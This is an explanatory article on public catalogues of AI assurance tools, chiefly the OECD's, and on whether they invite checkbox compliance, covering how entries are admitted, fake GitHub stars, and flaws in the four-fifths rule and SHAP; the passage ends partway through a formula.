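# Catalogues of AI assurance tools and checkbox compliance

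## What are catalogues of AI assurance tools, and how could one become a checklist?

A catalogue of AI assurance tools is a public, curated list of ways to check whether an AI system is fair, safe, transparent or otherwise trustworthy. Governments and international bodies publish these lists, but a listing does not oblige anyone to do anything. The central example is the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

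The worry about such lists is that they encourage checkbox compliance, in which an organisation meets the letter of a list to show that it did, whether or not this serves the list's purpose. A developer might choose a fairness test because it appears in the catalogue, run it once and put the result in a sales document. If the test is poor, the listing could protect it from scrutiny, because a buyer may not think to question a method from an OECD page.

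### From principles to tests

Most published sets of AI principles include fairness, but an engineer cannot tell from the word which test to run. Suppose a bank's model approves exactly those applicants who would repay a loan, and that they make up 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another. A test that compares overall approval rates shows a gap of 15 percentage points, while one that compares approval rates only among people who would repay shows no gap. Researchers use both tests, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) complain more generally in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* that frameworks for responsible AI lack the detail practitioners need.

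Someone who knows what to test for still has to find a method. The OECD explains in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that a catalogue is needed because many tools exist, but practitioners have trouble finding them and more trouble knowing which are the most effective. A list helps people find tools, but it helps them identify the most effective ones only if someone compares the entries. The OECD hopes that users will do this by sharing their experience.

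AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets stated criteria. This definition follows the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from the UK's former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where the possible criteria include regulations, standards, ethical guidelines and an organisation's own values.

The OECD defines a tool broadly, as almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from program code to staff workshops. In June 2026, for example, it added to its catalogue Amazon Nova Premier, a general-purpose AI model, and FlowMS, a product that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.

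A metric is a formula or test that turns a property of an AI system into a number. The 15-point gap in the bank example is a value of one metric, the demographic parity difference. One tool that the OECD listed in November 2026 calculates this metric from a data file the user uploads. A catalogue is a list of tools or metrics from which users choose, and it doesn't by itself require anyone to use them.

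### Who runs the catalogues

The OECD laid the groundwork for its catalogue in *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021), a framework for comparing tools that it planned to turn into a public database. The catalogue's partners now include the European Commission and the US standards agency NIST. The OECD accepts submissions from the public and automatically collects popular software. It still updates the catalogue, and added two entries on 12 November 2026.

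The UK's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques is a set of case studies in which organisations describe how they assured a particular system. A government team, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, built it with the trade association techUK and published it in June 2023, partly for people who buy AI for their companies. A GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, shows 75 case studies. It is less clear who looks after them. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) states that the government broke up the unit in January 2025 and moved its assurance work to another team in the same department. In July 2026 the government redistributed the whole department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and did not mention the Portfolio. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall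 shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that ministers admitted that September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the country's data protection commission launched AI Verify, a testing framework with accompanying software, in 2022. The AI Verify Foundation now publishes it. The foundation's premier members include IMDA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. AI Verify is easy to confuse with the foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), which sorts tests for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into five categories.

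That catalogue came out in October 2023 as a draft for discussion, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* still presents it as a draft open to comments, though the programme around it has continued to develop. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes a new scheme for accrediting testing firms and reports that independent testers have examined 30 applications through the foundation's test programme. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government added a starter kit for testing AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

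The Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue is a research product by Xia and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. They reviewed academic and other literature and drew from it eleven metrics for accountability, such as whether an organisation has defined roles and responsibilities. They built the catalogue partly because the OECD's metrics concentrated on technical properties of models and included none for accountability. Most of the eleven metrics are answered yes or no, and the researchers present the catalogue as a first step towards something more sophisticated. It is unclear whether CSIRO has maintained it since 2023.

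### A menu, a list of requirements and a score

Users of the OECD catalogue can choose any number of tools, or none, and nobody checks their choice. Cybersecurity has long used control frameworks, which are structured lists of security measures (controls) that an organisation adopts and that an auditor may check it against. A shop that accepts payment cards, for example, cannot choose which parts of the card industry's security standard to follow. Investors use ESG ratings, which are scores that a rating firm gives a company for its environmental, social and governance performance or risk. The rating firm picks the measures, and the company may never have asked for a score.

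These differences limit what can be learned from the older fields. Cybersecurity can show what happens to a list once auditors, contracts and insurers back it, and since breaches do become known, researchers can study whether organisations that passed an audit were actually safer. ESG ratings can show how companies respond when outsiders score them and what happens when raters disagree or change their rules. But the OECD does not score AI developers, and a vendor gains publicity from a listing rather than a grade that investors trade on, so the incentive to manipulate its catalogue is probably weaker. Both comparisons are decent evidence about what would happen if catalogues became requirements or scores, but poor evidence about whether they will.

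But the three kinds of list overlap, because the OECD menu contains checklists and scores as entries. Those added in November 2026 include a 13-point data protection checklist for companies in Qatar, a 30-check self-assessment for AI agents, and a directory that grades connectors between AI agents and outside software from A to D. Someone who picks one of these from the menu gets a list of requirements or a score.

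Singapore's materials go further. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* divides 11 principles into 106 process checks, has a spreadsheet version for tracking completion, and names compliance teams and external auditors among its intended users. It is voluntary, but it looks much more like a control framework than a menu. The Singapore evaluation catalogue ends by recommending that developers test a baseline of five attributes (bias, factuality, toxic output, robustness and data governance) before release, whatever the use. The AI Verify Foundation recommends this baseline despite warning a few pages earlier that faulty benchmarks and metrics can create a mistaken sense of confidence.

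### How a list can fail while everyone complies

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye, 2024) describes a rule of thumb that US employers use in hiring, which treats it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a screening program passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The ratio is 0.7, which is below four-fifths. The employer could find out why the program passes fewer women, or it could pass five more women and never call them for interview. The second option would raise the ratio to 0.8 without changing any woman's chance of a job. This is gaming, which means improving a score or gaining a listing without improving what it stands for.

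The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a different failure in 1977. They argued that organisations often adopt a formal structure, such as a policy, a department or a job title, because outsiders expect it. The structure brings legitimacy whether or not it suits the work. When it doesn't, managers keep it separate from the work itself. Sociologists call this gap between formal structure and actual practice decoupling.

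One AI Verify check shows how this could happen. It calls for an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence for it is a document containing the policy. In the version from the Singapore government, the company answers Yes, No or N/A. A company could write the policy in an afternoon, file it, truthfully answer Yes and run its chatbot exactly as before. (This is a hypothetical case, not a finding about any AI Verify user.)

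An independent measure of women's job prospects would show that the number in the hiring example has become misleading. Every record in the policy example is accurate, so an investigator would have to watch how staff and the chatbot deal with customers to find the failure.

### Four claims inside one worry

"The catalogue will become a checklist" bundles together several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

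1. Weak methods get onto the list. The way to test this is to compare listed methods with research on whether they measure what their makers say they measure. A review by Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, found that more than 38% of 18 AI governance tools (so seven of them) mentioned, recommended or used unsuitable measures. The sample included the OECD's repository as one tool among the 18, so the figure is not an error rate for catalogue entries.
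2. People read a listing as approval, or as a requirement. Both the OECD and the UK government state that they do not endorse what they list. Even so, the software vendor Holistic AI announced its OECD listings under the words "approved tools", and a course page, AI Singapore's *Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, suggests that such a catalogue can supply guidelines and standards "for AI developers to follow". Two web pages establish that the misreading happens, not that it is common. Tenders, contracts, audits and court decisions would be better evidence, because they could reveal a de facto requirement, something that no law demands but that buyers or auditors expect in practice.
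3. People game the list. Showing this takes a score or listing that improved while some independent measure of the same property did not.
4. Weak methods then stay on the list. Here the evidence is a matter of dates: when researchers discredited a method, and when, if ever, the people running the list removed it or added a warning.

Any of these can be true without the others, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for all. A catalogue full of bad methods does little harm if nobody consults it, and even excellent methods could invite gaming once buyers start asking for particular scores. The problem is serious when weak methods, reliance and persistence occur together. Kaye warns about this combination, saying that today's governance tools could become the basis of risk scores and fairness ratings that people later use to enforce laws.

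### The case for an open list

Catalogues arguably reduce the danger, because critics can find each listed tool's name and description. Without a public list, a company chooses its tests in private or buys them from a consultant, and outsiders may never learn what the tests were. In a presentation to an international standards committee, the AI Verify Foundation (2023) said that making its software open source lets the community contribute to the code and audit it. The OECD invites users to submit accounts of how a tool worked for them and links each account to the tool's entry.

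However, auditing code catches only some errors. A program can calculate the four-fifths ratio correctly and still be unsuitable for judging loan applications, because the rule comes from US employment practice. Kaye calls this an off-label use, meaning that someone applies a measurement method outside the purpose or setting it was designed for. To spot it, a reviewer needs to know the method's history and understand the new setting, which publishing the code does not make possible on its own.

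The World Privacy Forum review is still the best evidence for the optimists, because it shows publication leading to scrutiny. Governments had published so many governance tools that the review could compare examples from several continents with the scholarly criticism. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites the review when it acknowledges that not every assurance tool on the market reduces risk effectively. The roadmap also holds off on certifying assurance processes, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus on best practice that does not yet exist. However, the scrutiny came from an outside nonprofit that was looking for problems, not from people using the tools.

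## How does a tool get into the OECD catalogue?

Most tools enter the OECD catalogue in one of two ways. Either someone fills in a web form and OECD staff check what they wrote, or software finds a popular project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and adds it. Neither route includes a test of whether the tool works. Before the catalogue existed, the OECD said that it would not judge quality.

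### From a survey to a database

In early 2020 the OECD set up a working group to find practical ways to carry out its AI principles. A US government delegate, a policy director from Microsoft and a government affairs executive from IBM co-chaired it. The group ran a survey in June 2020 and received 75 submissions. The OECD reported in 2021 that 51% came from the private sector and 7% from the public sector, and that many of the technical tools came from large companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft.

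The submissions were hard to compare because some were software that anyone could reuse, some described a single project such as a fraud detection system, and some were just reports. The group kept the reusable ones and designed a framework to describe them under seven headings: description, origin, category, scope, relevance to AI principles, potential for adoption, and incentives to use the tool. A developer could use this information to look for, say, free fairness software that needs little data. However, the OECD wrote that the framework was not designed to assess the quality or completeness of any tool.

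The OECD's blog post *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI* told practitioners that the framework would help them determine how well a tool supports the OECD's principles. But in the OECD's published worked examples, representatives of the organisations that made the tools categorised them and graded their relevance to each principle. A high grade for fairness therefore meant that the maker thought its tool was highly relevant to fairness.

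The OECD released the framework on 28 June 2021, along with a plan for the database. Organisations would submit their own tools, and the OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, would vet the information. The OECD was also considering software that would gather information from the internet, though at that stage only to prefill entries. It is unclear exactly when the catalogue opened, but it was probably running by about June 2023. The DSIT page for the UK's Portfolio, first published on 7 June 2023, directs readers to it as a "one-stop-shop", though the page has been edited since.

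### Filling in the form

Anyone can now propose a tool, including people who had no part in making it. In *Contribute your tools and metrics to our catalogue*, the OECD tells practitioners that the catalogue "can only exist with your contributions".

The OECD's form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, is short. A contributor describes the tool in at most 80 words, explains its background and objectives, and provides at least one link, which can be to a website, a code repository or a Slack workspace (a group chat). The contributor then sorts the tool into categories that follow the 2021 framework and declares their relation to the tool. The OECD does not ask for test results, an independent evaluation or any other evidence that the tool works. The Secretariat reviews the entry before publishing it, but the OECD does not explain on the form why it would reject a tool.

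Metrics have their own form, the OECD's *Submit a metric to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, which appears to be a partly edited copy of the form for user experiences. It defines a metric as something that "aims to leverage a tool for trustworthy AI" and includes a request for an overview of "the use case". Someone submitting a fairness formula gets no prompt to explain why a better score would mean a fairer system.

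The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, adds published technical standards for AI to the catalogue in bulk from its own database and will keep adding new ones, according to Khullar in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. It leaves out standards that are still under development. These entries have at least passed a standards body's approval process, and the OECD requires less than that of all other entries.

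Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to update their entries. Its written rule is to remove any entry that nobody has updated for two years. Because the rule does not take quality into account, the maker of a poor test can keep it listed by updating the entry, and a sound test could be removed if its author changes jobs and nobody else updates it. Whether the OECD enforces the rule is a separate question. The OECD does not say who should update the entry for a tool that its software collected without the maker's involvement.

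### What "vetted" means

The OECD says its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in a disclaimer at the bottom of the same web page it says the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other.

The 2021 plan suggests a way to reconcile them. In it, the OECD promised to vet tools for "accuracy and neutrality of information", which could mean that staff check what the entry says about the tool but not the tool itself. The OECD probably means this but does not say so, and a company that reads on the form that the OECD will vet its submission could sincerely believe afterwards that its product had passed some sort of examination. Holistic AI's announcement of its "approved tools" may have come from such a belief.

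TrustedMCP, the directory that grades connectors for AI agents from A to D, shows the limits of such a check. According to the OECD entry, it bases each grade on four public checks: authentication, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and transport safety. A staff member could confirm within an hour that the directory exists and grades connectors this way. Buyers mostly want to know whether attackers compromise connectors graded A less often than those graded D. Someone would have to collect data on attacks to find out, and an entry can be accurate without including this information.

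Checking descriptions does seem to have some effect. The OECD's rules for people who write about their experience with a tool, *Submit a use case to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, require a neutral tone and no promotional language. Many of the tool entries from late 2026 read as though someone had applied the same rules to them. Some include caveats that vendors rarely volunteer in their own marketing. The entry for a security checklist based on work by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, states that OWASP has not endorsed it. The entry for xsoft comply, a record-keeping product for Korea's AI law, states that the product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance.

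But the results are uneven. The OECD's entry for *Privacy Impact Risk Assessment System for Remote Biometrics and Facial Recognition*, a product from the company Anekanta AI, repeats a claim that the product recommends the steps needed to comply with "all applicable laws and regulations". Facial recognition law differs between countries and sometimes between cities, so a short review could not have verified the claim, and the sentence should not have passed if accuracy is the standard.

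The UK Portfolio's managers asked for more. Contributors originally applied through a survey, techUK's *AI Assurance case studies*, and had to describe a real use of an assurance technique, not just a product. The survey asked who would act on the results and what the technique's main limitations were, giving "lack of clear thresholds" as an example. The government team, then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, promised to "sift and quality assure" the answers for relevance to AI assurance and to the government's regulatory principles, but this too did not test whether the technique worked. Scott, in *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, invited further case studies for a new edition that September, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *From principles to practice* (2023) opened submissions to organisations in every sector. DSIT later accepted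 submissions by email. None of these pages describes automated collection, which may be one reason the Portfolio has stayed much smaller than the OECD's list. Contributors are still mostly organisations describing their own work, but readers have a chance of learning where a technique falls short.

### Collecting popular code

The OECD's automated route begins with a program that retrieves AI-related projects from GitHub. The OECD takes only projects with many stars and forks. A star is something between a bookmark and a "like", and a fork is a copy that a user makes to work on. ChatGPT then fills in several fields, including which AI principles the tool serves, what it is for and who should use it. The OECD says that a review follows "to ensure data quality", but does not say who carries it out or how often ChatGPT gets a label wrong.

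It is also unclear how popular a repository has to be. The OECD's FAQ, *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, defines high popularity as the 99th percentile for forks and stars in one paragraph, but further down it gives the 90th percentile for each AI principle. If 1,000 repositories matched a principle, the 99th percentile would let in about 10 and the 90th about 100. One of the figures may be left over from an earlier version of the rule. Both were on the page in April and July 2026.

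There are decent reasons to use popularity. It is easy to measure, and it finds useful software whose developers would never bother with a form. Code with many users also has more people to notice its bugs. But stars measure attention, and they are a weak measure of use. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual usage.

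Stars are also for sale. Merchants usually offer them in batches of 50 or 100, and He and colleagues built a program called StarScout to estimate how many people buy them. It searched records of public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

- Throwaway accounts, which starred one repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and never did anything else on the site.
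- Accounts moving in lockstep. The program looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories in which every repository received 25 or more stars from the group within some 30-day period. Unconnected people would rarely produce this pattern by accident, but a merchant who has promised quick delivery to many customers would.

The researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars this way. Merchants' accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so the researchers discarded repositories with only a few fake stars. They kept a repository only if suspected fake stars made up more than 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's stars. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

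Suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated. In the worst month, July 2024, a study by He and colleagues linked 16.66% of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars to a fake star campaign. Most of the flagged repositories seem to have been short-lived and used to spread malware. The team manually sorted several hundred of those still online and found that 23% were spam or phishing. AI projects came next at 17%, and many of these were code for academic papers or start-up products.

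Nobody can directly confirm that a star is fake, so He and colleagues tested StarScout indirectly. It found 81% of the 847 repositories in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. Of all the repositories it flagged, 90% had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were involved in something illegitimate, but it doesn't prove that any particular one was. The researchers point out that even if StarScout were 99% precise, it would still have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories.

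Counting forks as well as stars gives the OECD little protection. About 7% of the accounts in the campaigns split their activity almost evenly between starring and forking, and the researchers believe these accounts belong to merchants who sell both.

The researchers did not examine the OECD catalogue, so their findings don't show that any tool in it has fake stars. A company that wanted a listing would have no reason to buy stars, because it could fill in the form for free. If bought stars do affect the catalogue, it is more likely to be a side effect. For example, a start-up might buy stars to impress investors, and the OECD's program would then pick up its repository. The human review would presumably catch obvious malware, but a reviewer looking at a working fairness toolkit with 3,000 stars can't easily tell how many are real.

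The larger problem is that even an honest star doesn't show whether a tool suits a particular use. A programmer may star a bias-testing toolkit because it is easy to install, or to remember it for later, without having any opinion on whether its tests suit hiring or lending.

### Metrics from a website that closed

For metrics, the OECD's program used Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and results. The program retrieved AI-related papers and identified the metrics in them. ChatGPT labelled some of the fields, and the OECD published the results.

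Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, published by CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to succeed it, gives the date as 24 or 25 July. The AI company Hugging Face announced a replacement almost immediately, but in June 2026 Niels, a member of its open-source team, wrote on a forum that he was still working on reviving the site. He was using AI agents to read the papers and checking the results himself.

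In July 2026, a year after Papers with Code closed, the OECD still named it as the source of new metrics and did not mention a substitute. The OECD may have switched to another source without updating the page. If not, the automated supply has stopped, and new metrics arrive only when someone submits them by hand.

The metrics already in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* vary in kind. In November 2025, its metrics page included SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for estimating which inputs influenced a model's output, and the Hellinger distance, a general statistical measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The Hellinger distance is mathematically sound, but people can use it to assess fairness only after deciding which distributions to compare and how large a gap is acceptable.

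Several of the descriptions on that page read like the papers they seem to come from. One begins "We propose a set of interrelated metrics", and another describes how "our proposed ShapleyVIC" improves on existing measures. Visitors who expect a neutral summary from an international organisation instead read the inventors' case for their own tools.

### What the catalogue contains

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available count, 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025. The OECD has added many since, and may have removed some. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental impact. Educational tools, such as training materials, were the rarest type.

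These figures depend on the OECD's labels, which Papademas and colleagues adopted without checking them against the tools. For tools from GitHub, the labels came from ChatGPT. The shortage of explainability tools might be partly due to labelling, because a program that explains a model's decisions could just as easily be labelled under transparency.

The 938 included 24 trust or quality marks, which are schemes that label an AI system as trustworthy if it meets set criteria. Most focus on testing and monitoring systems that developers have already built. Papademas and colleagues warn that relying too much on such late audits could lead to a "check-box oriented mentality". The worry is reasonable, but they counted categories and did not study how companies behave.

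Recent entries give a better idea of what the OECD will accept. Of 20 that it added between 3 June and 27 August 2026, about eight are not ways of checking an AI system at all:

| Entry | Added | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| FlowMS | 3 June | Software that finds unusual water use in Amazon's buildings |
| Fuel iX | 3 June | A commercial platform for building and running AI applications |
| SegMate | 3 June | A computer vision toolkit for work on climate change |
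| Amazon Nova Premier | 4 June | A commercial AI model |
| A guide from Greece | 25 June | Advice on using AI and writing prompts |
| ALIA | 20 August | Spain's public language models and related resources |
| GovAI (two entries) | 21 August | The Australian government's internal AI platform |

The count is rough because Fuel iX includes some monitoring and the Greek guide promotes responsible use. The other twelve fit the catalogue's name much better. They include a vulnerability scanner, a handbook on high-risk AI in policing and border control, and an energy rating for AI models.

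The OECD's definition of a tool helps explain some of the odd entries. On its submission form, the OECD defines a tool as something that helps put its AI principles into practice, and one of those principles covers sustainable development. A program that saves water arguably qualifies, even though it doesn't help anyone judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. Amazon Nova Premier is harder to defend. According to its entry, Amazon evaluated the model under Amazon's own safety framework for risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. That framework could reasonably be in a catalogue of assurance tools, but the OECD listed the model that needs assurance instead.

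GovAI appears twice, once as an educational tool and once as a technical one, so the number of entries is somewhat higher than the number of distinct tools.

Entries from the autumn fit the catalogue's purpose better. Of 20 entries that the OECD added between 12 October and 12 November 2026, nearly all are tests, checklists, security tools or compliance aids. The clearest exception is Bernstein, a program for running several AI agents at once, though it does include automated checks of their work. The OECD may have become stricter or received different submissions, but two batches of 20 are too few to tell.

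In principle, users could make up for the lack of testing before tools are listed. They can submit accounts of using a tool, which the OECD calls use cases, on a form that includes questions about whether they tried other tools and how those compared. If many people answered, buyers could learn which methods disappoint.

It is unclear how many of the tools have a use case, because the OECD's use case page showed 20 in April 2026 without giving a total. A few use cases describe a concrete result, such as a developer finding errors in a health care model with Google's What-If Tool. Others are closer to publicity, despite the rule about neutral language. One says that ChatGPT raises ethical concerns for businesses and that the GRACE platform, from the company 2021.AI, "provides a solution". Some tools have no use cases at all, including the *AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit*. Its unusually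 careful description includes warnings, from the people who wrote the toolkit, that it is optional, doesn't cover every risk and doesn't replace the assessments that the law requires.

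## How sound are the methods that such catalogues list?

The most direct evidence is a December 2023 review in which Kaye and Dixon found unsuitable measures in seven of 18 AI governance tools. They started with more than 30 documents and programs, mostly from governments and international bodies, and kept the 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. They then checked these for three methods that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule from US hiring, and the explanation methods SHAP and LIME.

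### What the reviewers counted

The test was loose because a tool counted if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated one of the bad methods, even though these are very different things.

| Tool | Why it counted |
|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms for public-sector AI | Mention of LIME as a possible way to explain a model |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | A workbook section on Shapley values, the basis of SHAP |
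| India's approach document on responsible AI | Mention of SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness methodology | Mention of the four-fifths rule and two fairness toolkits; an earlier companion document suggests SHAP or LIME but warns that they may introduce bias |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Software that runs SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | Mention of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit first developed by IBM |
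| OECD catalogue | 15 entries that include criticised methods |

AI Verify is the only one of the seven that clearly runs a criticised method in its own software. The Government Accountability Office has the weakest link to one. Its framework names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance. AI Fairness 360 includes the Disparate Impact Remover algorithm, whose documentation cites a 2015 paper that uses the 80% threshold. An auditor could follow the whole framework without ever calculating the ratio. So the figure is decent evidence that criticised methods have spread through official guidance, but it doesn't estimate how often that guidance leads to a wrong answer.

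The figure also depends on which methods the reviewers looked for. Kaye told Hendrix (2024) in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* that the reviewers concentrated on fairness and explainability because those two goals appear in AI governance everywhere. A tool with a poor privacy test and none of the three methods would have passed. The reviewers relied on academic criticism published between 2017 and 2023 rather than running experiments on the tools.

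Kaye counts "at least 12" weak items in the OECD catalogue in the findings, but lists 15 in an appendix. The counts probably differ because 12 of the 15 are SHAP, LIME or related methods, while the other three are fairness toolkits (Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing). The appendix lists SHAP and LIME twice each. It also includes Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, which use similar mathematics to estimate how valuable each piece of training data is, so criticism of SHAP as a way to explain decisions doesn't automatically apply to them. Even 15 is not a full count of the weak entries, because the reviewers looked for only three kinds of weakness.

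Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, told Andrews in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that the OECD knew about the concerns and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool. It was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. Her reply suggests that the OECD's promise to "vet" submissions covers only the tools' descriptions. The exchange was unusually friendly, perhaps because Dixon had helped to create the catalogue.

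### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection, issued in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths "generally" counts as evidence of adverse impact. But a smaller gap may also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

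The version in fairness software often lacks these exceptions. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how computer scientists turned the rule into a formula, called it "disparate impact" after the body of law it came from, and built it into popular toolkits. The formula only compares a ratio with a threshold, and it treats a ratio of exactly 0.8 as a failure, which the guidelines do not.

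Without the exceptions, the ratio does not account for how many people are involved. Suppose five men and five women apply for seven jobs, and the employer hires four of the men and three of the women. The selection rates are 80% and 60%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. But four to three is the most equal split possible with seven jobs.

The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the employer hires 50% of the men and 41% of the women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.82, so the employer passes. If men and women had the same chance, luck would produce a gap of more than about 1.4 percentage points only one time in 20. The actual gap is 9 points, and 900 more women would have jobs if the employer had hired them at the men's rate. Statisticians knew about both problems when the guidelines were new. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*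 found that in many situations the rule leads to large errors of both kinds.

When selection is rare, the result also depends on whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. Suppose a company selects 2% of men and 1% of women. The ratio of selection rates is 0.5, which clearly fails the test. The same decisions easily pass if the analyst compares rejection rates, which are 98% and 99% and have a ratio of 0.99.

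This matters little in US hiring, because the guidelines specify selection rates, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the formula elsewhere. For example, a welfare agency's fraud detector might flag 2% of claimants from one group and 1% from another. A programmer who counts the people flagged gets a ratio of 0.5, and one who counts the people not flagged gets 0.99. The employment guidelines don't help them choose, because in hiring it was safe to assume that being selected is good for you. Watkins and colleagues identify this hidden assumption as one of several things lost when the rule became a formula.

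The formula also differs from the guidelines in which groups it compares. The guidelines compare each group with the most successful one, while the formula divides everyone into a majority and a minority and compares the two. Suppose a company hires 50% of majority applicants, 30% of applicants from one minority and 60% from another minority of the same size. The formula merges the minorities into one group with a hiring rate of 45%, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Under the guidelines, the company would compare 30% with 60% and get 0.5.

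Even separate comparisons by race and by sex can miss disparities that affect a combination of the two, such as Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply to a company, which hires 20 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 20 Black women. It has hired 30% of the applicants of each sex and each race, so every ratio is 1, but a Black woman had half the chance of a white woman. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, and Kaye includes it among the risks of automated fairness tests that only consider a few predefined groups.

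### From US hiring to everywhere else

Raghavan and Kim stress in *Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that even in American employment law, the ratio is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They add that it often flags practices that do not deserve scrutiny and misses others that do.

The software leaves out the rest of the legal analysis, which Watkins and colleagues explain. A court first needs a relevant population. If women say that the fire service in Brooklyn discriminates against them, the court must decide whether to compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Then it needs a suitable statistical test, and courts give more weight to tests of significance than to the four-fifths ratio. If the disparity is real, the employer can still argue that its hiring practice is necessary for the business, and in some fields regulators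 will ask whether a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well.

Replacing the ratio with a significance test would fix the errors with ten applicants and with 20,000. The welfare agency would still have to determine which outcome is harmful, and the court would still have to determine which population to use. Raghavan and Kim similarly argue that some tests comparing selection rates are more statistically robust than others, but that all of them share some critical limitations.

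The 80% figure has even less authority outside US hiring. American agencies adopted it as a convention to help them decide which employers to look at, not as an estimate of how much inequality is acceptable in lending, medicine or policing, and other countries have their own discrimination laws. Kaye told VentureBeat that the rule had nonetheless turned up in tools used in Singapore, India and other countries, including in settings unrelated to employment. This is the clearest case of off-label use in the review, although only one of the 18 tools named the rule directly. In the others it was inside a toolkit, where a user would be unlikely to notice it.

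The rule is reasonable as a first check. It takes a minute to calculate, and a lender that gets a ratio of 0.6 knows it should investigate. In June 2023, the head of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) described it as "a check" that federal investigators use at the start. The rule does harm when a company passes and therefore stops investigating. Some sellers of hiring software may encourage this. Kaye cites a 2019 study of 18 vendors in which three explicitly mentioned the rule and several claimed to test their models for bias and fix whatever they found.

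The EEOC may soon drop the rule. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The statutory ban on practices with an unjustified disparate impact would remain, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Software around the world would also still contain the rule's threshold, even though the agency best known for it had dropped it.

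### SHAP and the problem of shared credit

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive exPlanations, adapts a method that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining. SHAP treats a model's input features as the players and its prediction as the winnings. For a model that predicts house prices in California, it might give the age of local houses a value of −0.22 and local income a value of +0.92. The values for all the features add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

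For a model with n features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

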